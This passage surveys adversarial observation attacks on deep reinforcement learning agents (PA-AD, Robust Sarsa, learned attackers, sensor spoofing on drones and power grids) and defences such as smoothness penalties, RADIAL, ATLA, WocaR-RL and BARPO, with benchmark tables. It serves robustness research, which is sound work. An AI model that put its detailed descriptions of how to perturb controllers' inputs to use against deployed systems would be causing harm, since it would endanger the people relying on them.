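
In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack in which a learner decides which way to push the agent's action and a gradient search then finds an observation that pushes it that way. For Ant, the learner chooses 8 numbers, one per motor, instead of a perturbation for each of 111 inputs. The gradient search requires access to the agent's network.

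The average returns of ordinary PPO agents under the various attacks were:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| The agent's own critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
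| Learned attacker of 2021 | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The Robust Sarsa attack nearly stops the half-cheetah and Ant. The learned attackers make them run backwards, so their returns are negative. On three of the four robots, the attack through the agent's own critic was at best modestly better than random noise, so training on it could do little to prepare an agent for the attacks at the bottom of the table.

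A learned attacker can fail too. PA-AD did less damage than the 2021 attacker on the half-cheetah, though the gap is about the size of the variation between episodes. On Atari games the 2021 method barely worked, since it has to learn a perturbation for every pixel. It only reduced a DQN agent's score on Pong from 21 to 20. With perturbations limited to the same size, about a twentieth of one brightness level, the worst-action attack of Pattanaik and colleagues reduced the score to 14, and PA-AD reduced it to −21.

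### Adversarially trained agents against learned attackers

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues also repeated the adversarial training of PPO agents with a critic-based attack. They trained 21 agents per robot and reported the one with the median attacked return, which is an agent's lowest return under six kinds of attack, including the learned one. The six kinds comprised hundreds of separate attackers in all.

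| Robot | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,755 | 291 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,058 | 733 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 3,469 | −672 |

The hopper earned 2,755 without an attack, up from 174 in 2020, so the earlier collapse was not typical of the method. The new results are still poor, because training reduced the return without an attack by between 9% and 39%, and it raised the return under attack on only two of the four robots and lowered it on the others. The largest gain was on the half-cheetah, which stopped running backwards. Its return under attack was 447, only 6% of what an ordinary half-cheetah earns without an attack.

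An agent can also train alongside a learned attacker, a method that the next section describes. Sun and colleagues tested whether protection against one learned attacker extends to another. Ant agents that had trained alongside the 2021 kind of attacker earned 3,765 against a fresh attacker of that kind and only 220 against PA-AD. That is a steep drop, but PA-AD reduced the ordinary agent to −2,580, so much of the protection did carry over. In the other direction, agents that had trained alongside PA-AD did almost as well against the 2021 attacker as agents that had trained on it, with 3,694 on Ant. (All of these agents also had a memory and a smoothness penalty, which may account for part of their robustness.)

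However, the hopper that trained alongside PA-AD earned 2,521 against PA-AD but only 1,529 against the 2021 attacker, even though PA-AD is the much stronger attack on an ordinary hopper. The strongest attack therefore depends on the agent and how it was trained.

### Single-step and multi-step attacks on a power grid

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) reports a small test of transfer in both directions. The agent manages the voltage of a simulated power network with 123 connection points by setting capacitors, transformers, solar inverters and batteries once an hour. The attacker falsifies the voltage readings by up to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is normal and the safe range is 0.95 to 1.05.

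The experiment closely resembles the 2017 method because it uses double DQN and a loss built around the action with the lowest Q value. One agent trained on attacks with a single gradient step and another on attacks with up to 20 steps. Both agents stored the attacked observation as the next state, so the false readings entered their training targets. The tests covered 50 simulated days. A violation is one reading outside the safe range at one connection point.

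| Training | Clean return | Single-step: return | Single-step: violations | Multi-step: return | Multi-step: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Single-step | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | −10.35 | 257 |
| Multi-step | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | −8.49 | 0 |

Training on the multi-step attack carried over fully to the single-step attack in terms of violations, but the agent switched devices more often. It made 8.69 switches per step, 39% more than under the attack it had trained on. That figure overstates the extra switching caused by training on a different attack, because the agent trained on single-step attacks also made 7.58 switches per step against them. The difference between the two agents is 15%.

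The agent trained on single-step attacks had 257 violations under the multi-step attack, 95% fewer than the ordinary agent. This was also fewer than the 650 violations the ordinary agent had with no attack. Chung and Zhang describe the result as a failure to compensate for the stronger attack, which is too harsh.

That last comparison also calls for caution. The ordinary agent learned more slowly than the others and had the lowest clean return, so some of its violations under attack may come from poor control. There was only one agent of each kind. Both attacks follow the gradient of the same loss, so the test changed the attack algorithm about as little as possible, and neither agent faced a learned attacker.

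### Safe-control agents under a new attack

A larger change of algorithm gave worse results. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that must keep a safety cost low while earning reward. In CarCircle and DroneCircle, each step beyond a boundary adds 1 to the cost. In DroneRun, the drone incurs a cost when it leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit. Episodes last up to 300 steps.

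The agents came from the team behind *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, whose argument for adversarial training appeared earlier. Some had trained on attacks that seek the highest predicted reward or the highest predicted cost, and others on random noise. Their average costs under the new attack, with ε = 0.10, were:

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
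|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Highest-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Highest-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |

Under random noise of the same size, the three retrained CarCircle agents had safety costs between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the ordinary agent, a reduction of at least two-thirds. Under the new attack, training reduced the cost by only a quarter to a third, so testing with noise alone would have overstated the benefit. On DroneRun, all three kinds of training increased the agent's cost, by factors of 1.6 to 4.

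The noise-trained agents provide a control group, which the 2017 experiments lacked. On CarCircle, training on deliberate attacks beat training on noise by only 5 to 7 points of cost. The gap was much wider on DroneRun, but both kinds of training did harm there. Each number comes from a single agent, so the differences between training methods could easily be due to chance. If the agents were trained with a budget below 0.10, the test used both a larger budget and a different algorithm than training did.

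The new attack doesn't use the agent's network, so an attacker with full access to it might do more damage than the table shows. Agents trained with a smoothness penalty, which the next section covers, had lower costs on all three tasks.

Some agents that had never trained under attack did well by driving slowly. In Fan and colleagues' tests on CarRun, a car version of the corridor task, these agents earned rewards of 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853 for the ordinary agent. They incurred no cost at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their costs rose to between 29 and 68, still far below the ordinary agent's 257. This is one of the few results on how protection weakens as the budget grows, and it fits the explanation that a safety margin gives an agent room for error.

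### Driving agents and other vehicles

Protection carried over much better in a driving study, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026). Its adversary attacks the environment by controlling other vehicles, and the agent's readings stay correct. The study trained agents on recorded traffic, either alone or with one of several adversaries added, then tested each group against all the adversaries. In the study's own method, ADV-0, the adversary keeps adapting to the agent's current weaknesses. None of the agents had trained against SAGE, one of the test adversaries. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each.

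| Trained on | Recorded traffic | Heuristic | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
| Heuristic adversary | 20.1 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 26.1 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.9 |

Every kind of adversarial training reduced crashes in every test, including the one with SAGE. The averages don't support the study's claim that the rival methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against others. Training on ADV-0 led to the fewest crashes in every test, including the CAT tests, where agents trained on ADV-0 crashed 27.1% of the time and agents trained on CAT crashed 31.3% of the time.

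That pattern suggests that the agents became better drivers in general. ADV-0 training reduced crashes by 24% in recorded traffic and by 22% against SAGE, so the relative gain was almost the same with or without an adversary. This hardly matters for road safety, but it weakens the evidence that agents learn to resist attackers. The adversaries are also similar, since they all make ordinary vehicles manoeuvre dangerously, and a car cutting in front of the agent looks much the same whichever algorithm planned it.

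### Drones with a different sensor under attack

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the attack moves to another sensor. They trained simulated drones with a version of RARL whose adversary interferes with the sensors instead of applying forces. A mission succeeds if the drone ends within 5 metres of its goal.

When the training had covered the sensor under attack, the drones completed 82% of missions with a false GPS and 78% with a false gyroscope, and none crashed. When the training had covered only one sensor and the attack came through another, almost nothing worked:

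| Training attack | Test attack | Missions completed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% |

An ordinary drone crashed every time under either single-sensor attack, so the training prevented some crashes. The tests were also possible to pass, since the paper's own method completed 60% of missions in the first test and 70% in the third. That method learns from a simulator that reveals the attack during training.

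The attacks differ in pattern as well as in sensor, since the false GPS position drifts slowly while the false gyroscope reading oscillates. The pattern matters even when the sensor stays the same. When the GPS error grew gradually, in ramps or small stairs within the usual range, the RARL drones completed only 63% of missions and crashed in 18%. Part of the failure in the table may therefore come from the change in pattern. Testing the same pattern on both sensors would separate the effect of the pattern from that of the sensor.

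One plausible explanation is that a drone trained on false GPS readings learns to rely more on its other sensors, which leaves it more exposed when one of those gives false readings. Dash and colleagues did not measure this, but the explanation would also fit Erdem and Üre's finding about adversaries that split their attack between observations and actions.

### Which kinds of transfer hold up, and how to test them

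The evidence is strongest for transfer from a stronger attack to a weaker one within the same budget and the same part of the system, where theory also predicts success. Transfer to a stronger attack algorithm is partial at best, and on DroneRun training did harm. Training on one-step attacks gives no reliable protection against an attacker trained on the finished agent. The little evidence available on larger budgets shows protection weakening. Protection clearly failed to transfer to attacks on another sensor in the drone experiments, but these covered only one simulator and one training method.

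Many of these results would be easier to interpret if the tests had been stricter. Each test should train the attacker against the finished agent instead of reusing one that was strong against another agent. It should also include more than one kind of attacker, as the hopper that resisted PA-AD shows, and more than one training run of the agent, because the same kind of training produced clean returns of 174 and 2,755 on the same robot.

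Testers should report the clean return next to the attacked return, because the difference alone can mislead. The half-attacked Walker2d agent of 2020 lost less than one point under the worst of five attacks, but its clean return was already −11. On tasks with safety limits, testers should also report the safety cost, which can rise even when the return does not fall. As the attack budget grew, the ordinary DroneRun agent's attacked return rose from 829 to 964 while its cost rose from 9 to 256. Total cost can mislead too, because an episode that ends early has less time to accumulate it. On DroneCircle, the largest attacks ended 94% of episodes early, so total cost fell even though the cost per step kept rising.

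## Training methods proposed in response

Training on gradient attacks prepares an agent for the false observations that one search method finds. Researchers responded by changing what the agent optimises. Some methods limit how far a false observation can change the agent's actions. Others train the agent against an attacker that keeps learning, or estimate the lowest return that any permitted attack could cause.

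### Smoother policies

An observation attack does harm only by changing the agent's actions, so it can do little to a policy whose action probabilities barely change within B(s). Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this in 2020. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s without an attack, and V_att(s) the expected return under the most harmful attack. Then, for every state,

V(s) − V_att(s) ≤ C × max over s′, and over ŝ in B(s′), of D( π(· | s′), π(· | ŝ) )

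Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of actions under two distributions. The constant C is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward.

The bound is a reason to keep D small, but it is too loose to be a usable guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 19,802, although no return can exceed 100. The inequality therefore gives no information unless D is below about 0.005 everywhere.

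Three steps turn the bound into a penalty for PPO:

1. Replace D, which is hard to compute, with a quantity that limits it. D is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions.
2. Suppose the policy draws each component of its action from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σᵢ. The divergence is then ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ².
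3. Nobody can search every state for the worst one, so add up the states that the agent visited.

The result is

penalty = ½ Σ over visited s of max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

The maximal action difference attack maximises the inner sum. But the agent still acts on true observations during training, and the false ones appear only in the loss. For DDPG, the penalty uses the distance between the two actions. For DQN, it is designed to keep the preferred action's Q value the highest throughout B(s).

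One method searches for the inner maximum with noisy gradient steps, but it may miss the worst observation. The alternative is to calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for all of B(s).

The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic. Suppose two readings are 0.5 and 0.2 and each may be wrong by up to 0.1. The true values lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], so a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie in [0.5, 1.1]. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives an interval for the action that covers every observation in the set, including those a search would never reach.

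The intervals can be too wide, though. If two units both output the first reading and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method, convex relaxation, and trained the network to reduce the resulting upper limit on the maximum penalty.

In Pong, agents trained with either version kept the full score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level. The limits guaranteed none of the actions of the agent trained by search. For the agent trained with the limits, they guaranteed every action in the test episodes, and therefore its score. In the racing game RoadRunner, they guaranteed only 47.5% of actions. Zhang and colleagues consider a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

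On the hopper, the agent trained by search earned a reward of 1,403 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 733 for ordinary PPO and 42 for the agent attacked on half of its training steps. The agent trained with output limits earned 1,224. It also came second on the other two robots in the PPO tests, perhaps because wide limits make the penalty stricter than necessary.

### RADIAL

A uniform penalty treats a harmless change of action like a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which also uses limits on the network's output but weights them by what is at stake. For DQN, each alternative action b adds

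(Q(a) − Q(b)) × max( 0, upper limit of Q(b) − lower limit of Q(a) + margin )

where a is the action taken, b is worth less than a, and the margin is half the difference between their values. Take the three actions worth 10, 9 and 0 again, and suppose that attacks can move each estimate by up to 4. The action worth 9 adds 1 × 7.5 to the loss. The action worth 0 adds 10 × 3 = 30, even though its interval does not overlap with the best action's. Training therefore concentrates on keeping the terrible action out of reach.

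For PPO, which can handle continuous actions, RADIAL minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under attack. It uses plain interval arithmetic, and training on the Atari games took 17 hours, compared with 35 for the smoothness penalty.

### Training against a learned attacker

A smooth network does not make a policy safe. In the small grid world from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, false observations drove the agent into a trap even though it had no neural network. They therefore trained the agent alongside an attacker that plans over whole episodes, a method they called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent and attacker take turns learning, as in RARL, but this attacker falsifies the observations instead of pushing the robot.

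The agent's update uses the false observations. Training its policy and value estimate on the true states gave worse results.

When the attacker is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary problem of incomplete information, where memory helps. In the grid world, a solver for such problems found a policy with only eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack's effect. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Each cell below gives the clean return and then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, for the median of 21 agents.

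| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

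The paper's text says plain ATLA beat the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows the reverse. Plain ATLA nearly failed on Ant, whose 111 inputs give an attacker many ways to exploit an uneven network. Memory alone did not help either, as ordinary agents with an LSTM earned between −886 and 1,259 under attack.

The combination had the highest attacked return on all four robots. On the half-cheetah, the penalty alone lost about half of the ordinary agent's clean return, and the combination avoided most of that loss. Raising the penalty's weight further did not work as well as the combination. At the largest weight, the hopper's clean return fell to 1,436.

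The attacker needs its own episodes, which roughly doubles the amount of training needed. The agent also learns to beat the attackers it trains against, but not necessarily others, as the Ant agents' steep drop against PA-AD showed.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, describe two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Two policies can be equally smooth, yet a slight change of direction is fatal only on the route by the bomb. Their method, WocaR-RL, accounts for this with a second critic, Q_worst, which estimates the return if an attacker interferes at every later step. It learns from stored transitions:

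1. Take a record of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Use limits on the policy's output to find A(s′), the set of actions that some observation in B(s′) could induce.
3. Move Q_worst(s, a) towards r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′).

Suppose the actions in s′ have worst-case values of 10, 9 and 0. If false observations can induce only the first two, the target uses 9. If they can also induce the third, it uses 0. In the earlier example of the stumble and the cliff, this critic would include the 20-point loss at the edge, which the ordinary critic left out.

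Estimating Q_worst doesn't require running an attack, because the limits on the policy's output determine which actions an attacker could induce. These limits include every action that an attack within the budget can induce, and may include some that no attack can. Q_worst would therefore be a lower bound on the return under any such attack if its values were exact, but a trained network only approximates them. With continuous actions, the minimum is also approximate because it is computed with 50 steps of gradient descent.

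The agent maximises a weighted mixture of its ordinary objective and Q_worst. It is also trained with a smoothness penalty, which has more weight in states where the best and worst actions differ most, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong.

WocaR-RL needed half as many training steps as ATLA and RADIAL on three robots, and three-quarters as many on Ant. In the worst case, its Walker2d agent received 20% more reward than an agent trained alongside PA-AD. The WocaR-RL agent lowered its body, while the agent trained alongside PA-AD hopped on one leg.

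The results on Atari were more modest. Under PA-AD with a budget of three brightness levels, WocaR-RL scored 754 on BankHeist, against 508 for RADIAL and 489 for the smoothness penalty. On RoadRunner it scored 8,239, the best of the four agents tested but less than a fifth of its clean score of 44,156.

### Minimising regret

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the worst case can be too conservative. They minimise regret, which they define as a policy's clean return minus its attacked return. This doesn't obviously make an agent less conservative, as three invented policies show:

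| Policy | Clean return | Worst attacked return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Cautious | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Nearly idle | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Max-min selects the cautious policy, while minimizing regret alone selects the nearly idle one. Regret here compares a policy only with itself, whereas in decision theory it usually compares a choice with the best alternative. The objective should therefore also include the ordinary return, and Belaire and colleagues say their approach can balance the two.

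Exact regret is too hard to optimise, so they add up a simpler quantity at each step: the reward for an action in the observed state, minus the lowest reward for the same action in any nearby state. In their version of DQN, the learning target for an observation z and action a is

R(z, a) − min over s near z of R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ of δ(z′, a′)

where δ is the learned estimate of accumulated regret and z′ is the next observation. A car that sees a gap of 20 metres might earn 1 for accelerating, but −10 if the true gap is 15. Accelerating then adds 11 to the regret. The agent learns to leave enough room for errors in its distance sensor.

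This works when a mistake immediately changes the reward. On the cart-pole, every step earns 1 whichever way the agent pushes, so the formula cannot distinguish a good push from a bad one.

Belaire and colleagues compared the methods on a highway-driving task in which an attacker chooses about six to eight moments to attack. All agents scored over 22 without attacks. Attacks changed the RADIAL agent's action in only 5% of attempts, but its score fell to 4.2. The WocaR-RL agent's action changed in 12% of attempts, and its score fell to 6.6. The three regret-based agents scored between 9.9 and 20.1 under attack, although their actions changed in 10% to 60% of attempts.

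The scores presumably cover only episodes in which an attack succeeded, because at 5% most episodes would have no successful attack and would score above 22. If attempts succeed independently, the RADIAL agent would average about 17 over all episodes and the regret-based DQN agent about 10. The results support the narrower claim that regret training limits the damage from a successful attack.

### There may be no best policy

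With all these methods, if the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to be random, and there may be no single policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved both limits with the three-state environment, in which moving on earns a reward only in state 1, staying earns one only in states 2 and 3, and the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

There are eight deterministic policies. Six of them stay on seeing some states and move on after seeing others, so the attacker can always induce the wrong action, and the return is 0. The other two ignore what they see, as do policies that stay with a fixed probability. The attacker has no power over any of these, and their discounted returns are:

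| Probability of staying | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No deterministic policy matches the even coin toss from all three states, which proves the first claim. For the second claim, a policy that is best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3. If it had any chance of moving on after seeing some state, the attacker could show it that state and lower the return. The policy must therefore always stay, which earns nothing from state 1. Other policies earn something from state 1, so no policy is best from every state.

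A designer can avoid the second problem by averaging over starting states. If all three states are equally likely, always staying earns an average of 66.7 and the coin toss earns 50.

In this example, an agent that has memory and can see its rewards avoids nearly all of the difficulty. It stays until a step earns nothing, then moves on once. This earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the attacker shows.

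### Why worst-case training gives low returns

The three-state attacker is unusually powerful because it can disguise a state as one that calls for the opposite action. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) considers only false observations that have the same best action as the true state. Under that condition, the policy with the highest clean return also has the highest attacked return, so in theory robustness does not require giving up clean return. The condition is hard to meet for a robot, because its ideal torques usually change at least slightly with every change of state.

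In a December 2025 study, Li and colleagues examined why training still seems to force a choice between high return without attacks and high return under attack. They compared ordinary PPO with training against the attack that lowers the return most. They then ran the other methods on the same robots, training 17 agents with each and reporting the median. Each table cell gives the return without attacks, followed by the lowest return under six attacks, including both kinds of learned attacker.

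| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
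| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training lowered the clean return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. The policies on the way to a good one are often vulnerable to attack, and the strongest attacker makes their returns very low, so training stops at a poor but robust policy before reaching the good one. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

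Li and colleagues' method, BARPO, replaces the attacker that lowers the return most with one that changes the action probabilities most, and adds the ordinary PPO objective. The ordinary objective accounts for much of the recovery in clean returns. When they also added it to worst-case training, the clean returns came close to BARPO's or slightly exceeded them on three robots. BARPO's returns under attack were still higher, by 8% on Walker2d, 19% on Hopper, 138% on Ant and 193% on HalfCheetah.

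BARPO is in effect adversarial training with the maximal action difference attack. Its success suggests that the failures of adversarial training in 2020 and 2021 had a lot to do with the choice of attack and with how researchers mixed attacked and ordinary experience. The comparison also weakens the claims for WocaR-RL, which did better under attack than the smoothness penalty on two robots and worse on the other two.

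### Choosing which version of the agent to keep

Developers usually save copies of an agent during training and keep the one with the highest return when it is not under attack. A training method from May 2026 instead keeps the copy that performs best under attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, applied it to four simulated robots that share one policy and must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid within 64 steps. Each robot sees only the five-by-five area around it, and a wrong turn by one can block the others.

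The recipe starts from an ordinary PPO policy and combines four measures:

1. Replace 30% of the observations in each batch with attacked ones. The attacks come from a frozen copy of the original policy, because an attacker that changed with the agent made the policy stop exploring.
2. Add the smoothness penalty, using a five-step search for the worst observation.
3. Add a similar penalty for random noise.
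4. Every four rounds, test the agent on separate maps under one-step and ten-step gradient attacks, with budgets of 0.10 and 0.20. Keep the version with the highest average success.

A second version of the recipe continues training with an added term that rewards the policy for preferring the same action by a wide margin when Gaussian noise disturbs the observation. The tests used new maps and 21 settings of five kinds of disturbance, with 30 episodes per setting. Success is the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

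| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Recipe | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Recipe with margin term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

The gain in the worst setting is large, but its size is uncertain. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20. Yet a ten-step attack with the same budget left ordinary PPO at 72.5%, even when Ahmed took the lowest result from five random starts. Oddly, the simpler attack did much more damage, and Ahmed does not explain why. Under the ten-step attack, the full recipe beat ordinary PPO by 10 percentage points at a budget of 0.20 and by 33 points at 0.30.

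Choosing a version of the agent by its success under attack, rather than its clean success, usually selected a later version with slightly lower clean reward and much better worst-case results. There are no separate figures for this step, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Selection and testing used different maps but the same two kinds of gradient attack, so the selection favours agents that resist those attacks. Ahmed did not test a learned attacker. Ahmed repeated the margin training three times, and results in the worst setting ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%, but the two policies it builds on were trained only once.

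When the margin term was applied afterwards, to a copy trained to imitate the finished agent, success without an attack fell to 57.5%. The copy encountered situations that the original had never visited. It still had the best certificate, which is the average size of perturbation that provably leaves the action unchanged. That certificate applies only to a version of the policy that adds noise to its observations and takes a vote among the resulting actions. Running any of the agents this way lowers success without an attack to about 65%.

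### Outside the budget and the norm

None of these methods gives any guarantee for a larger budget. Output limits apply only inside B(s), and a network's output can be nearly constant there but change abruptly just outside it. Training against a learned attacker gives no guarantee even within the budget, because a better attacker may exist. The regret formula covers only nearby states, so it can omit the consequences of a larger error.

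A guarantee for one norm partly carries over to another. No component of a perturbation can be larger than the perturbation's l2 length, so a limit that holds for every l-infinity attack of size ε also holds for every l2 attack of size ε. But an l2 guarantee of size ε covers l-infinity attacks only up to size ε/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For the hopper, which has 11 inputs, that is about 0.3ε.

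Results are more encouraging for attacks that exceed the training budget. Oikarinen and colleagues trained Hopper agents with a budget of 0.075 and doubled it for the test, using the maximal action difference attack. The RADIAL agent scored 2,499, compared with 2,248 for the agent trained with the smoothness penalty and 970 for ordinary PPO. On Atari, they trained agents to withstand changes of one brightness level and tested them with changes of five. RADIAL kept its full 21 points on Pong, while the smoothness-penalty agent fell to −19.75. On RoadRunner, RADIAL's score dropped from 44,495 to 23,820, and the smoothness-penalty agent's from 45,870 to 3,350. These tests did not include attackers trained against the finished agents, so worst-case scores at the larger budgets may be much lower.

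Some attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, exceed any small perturbation budget because they change a few pixels by a large amount. Liang and colleagues leave these patch attacks to later work. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their method does not address changes in the environment, and that words like "certified" may lead non-experts to rely on it too much.
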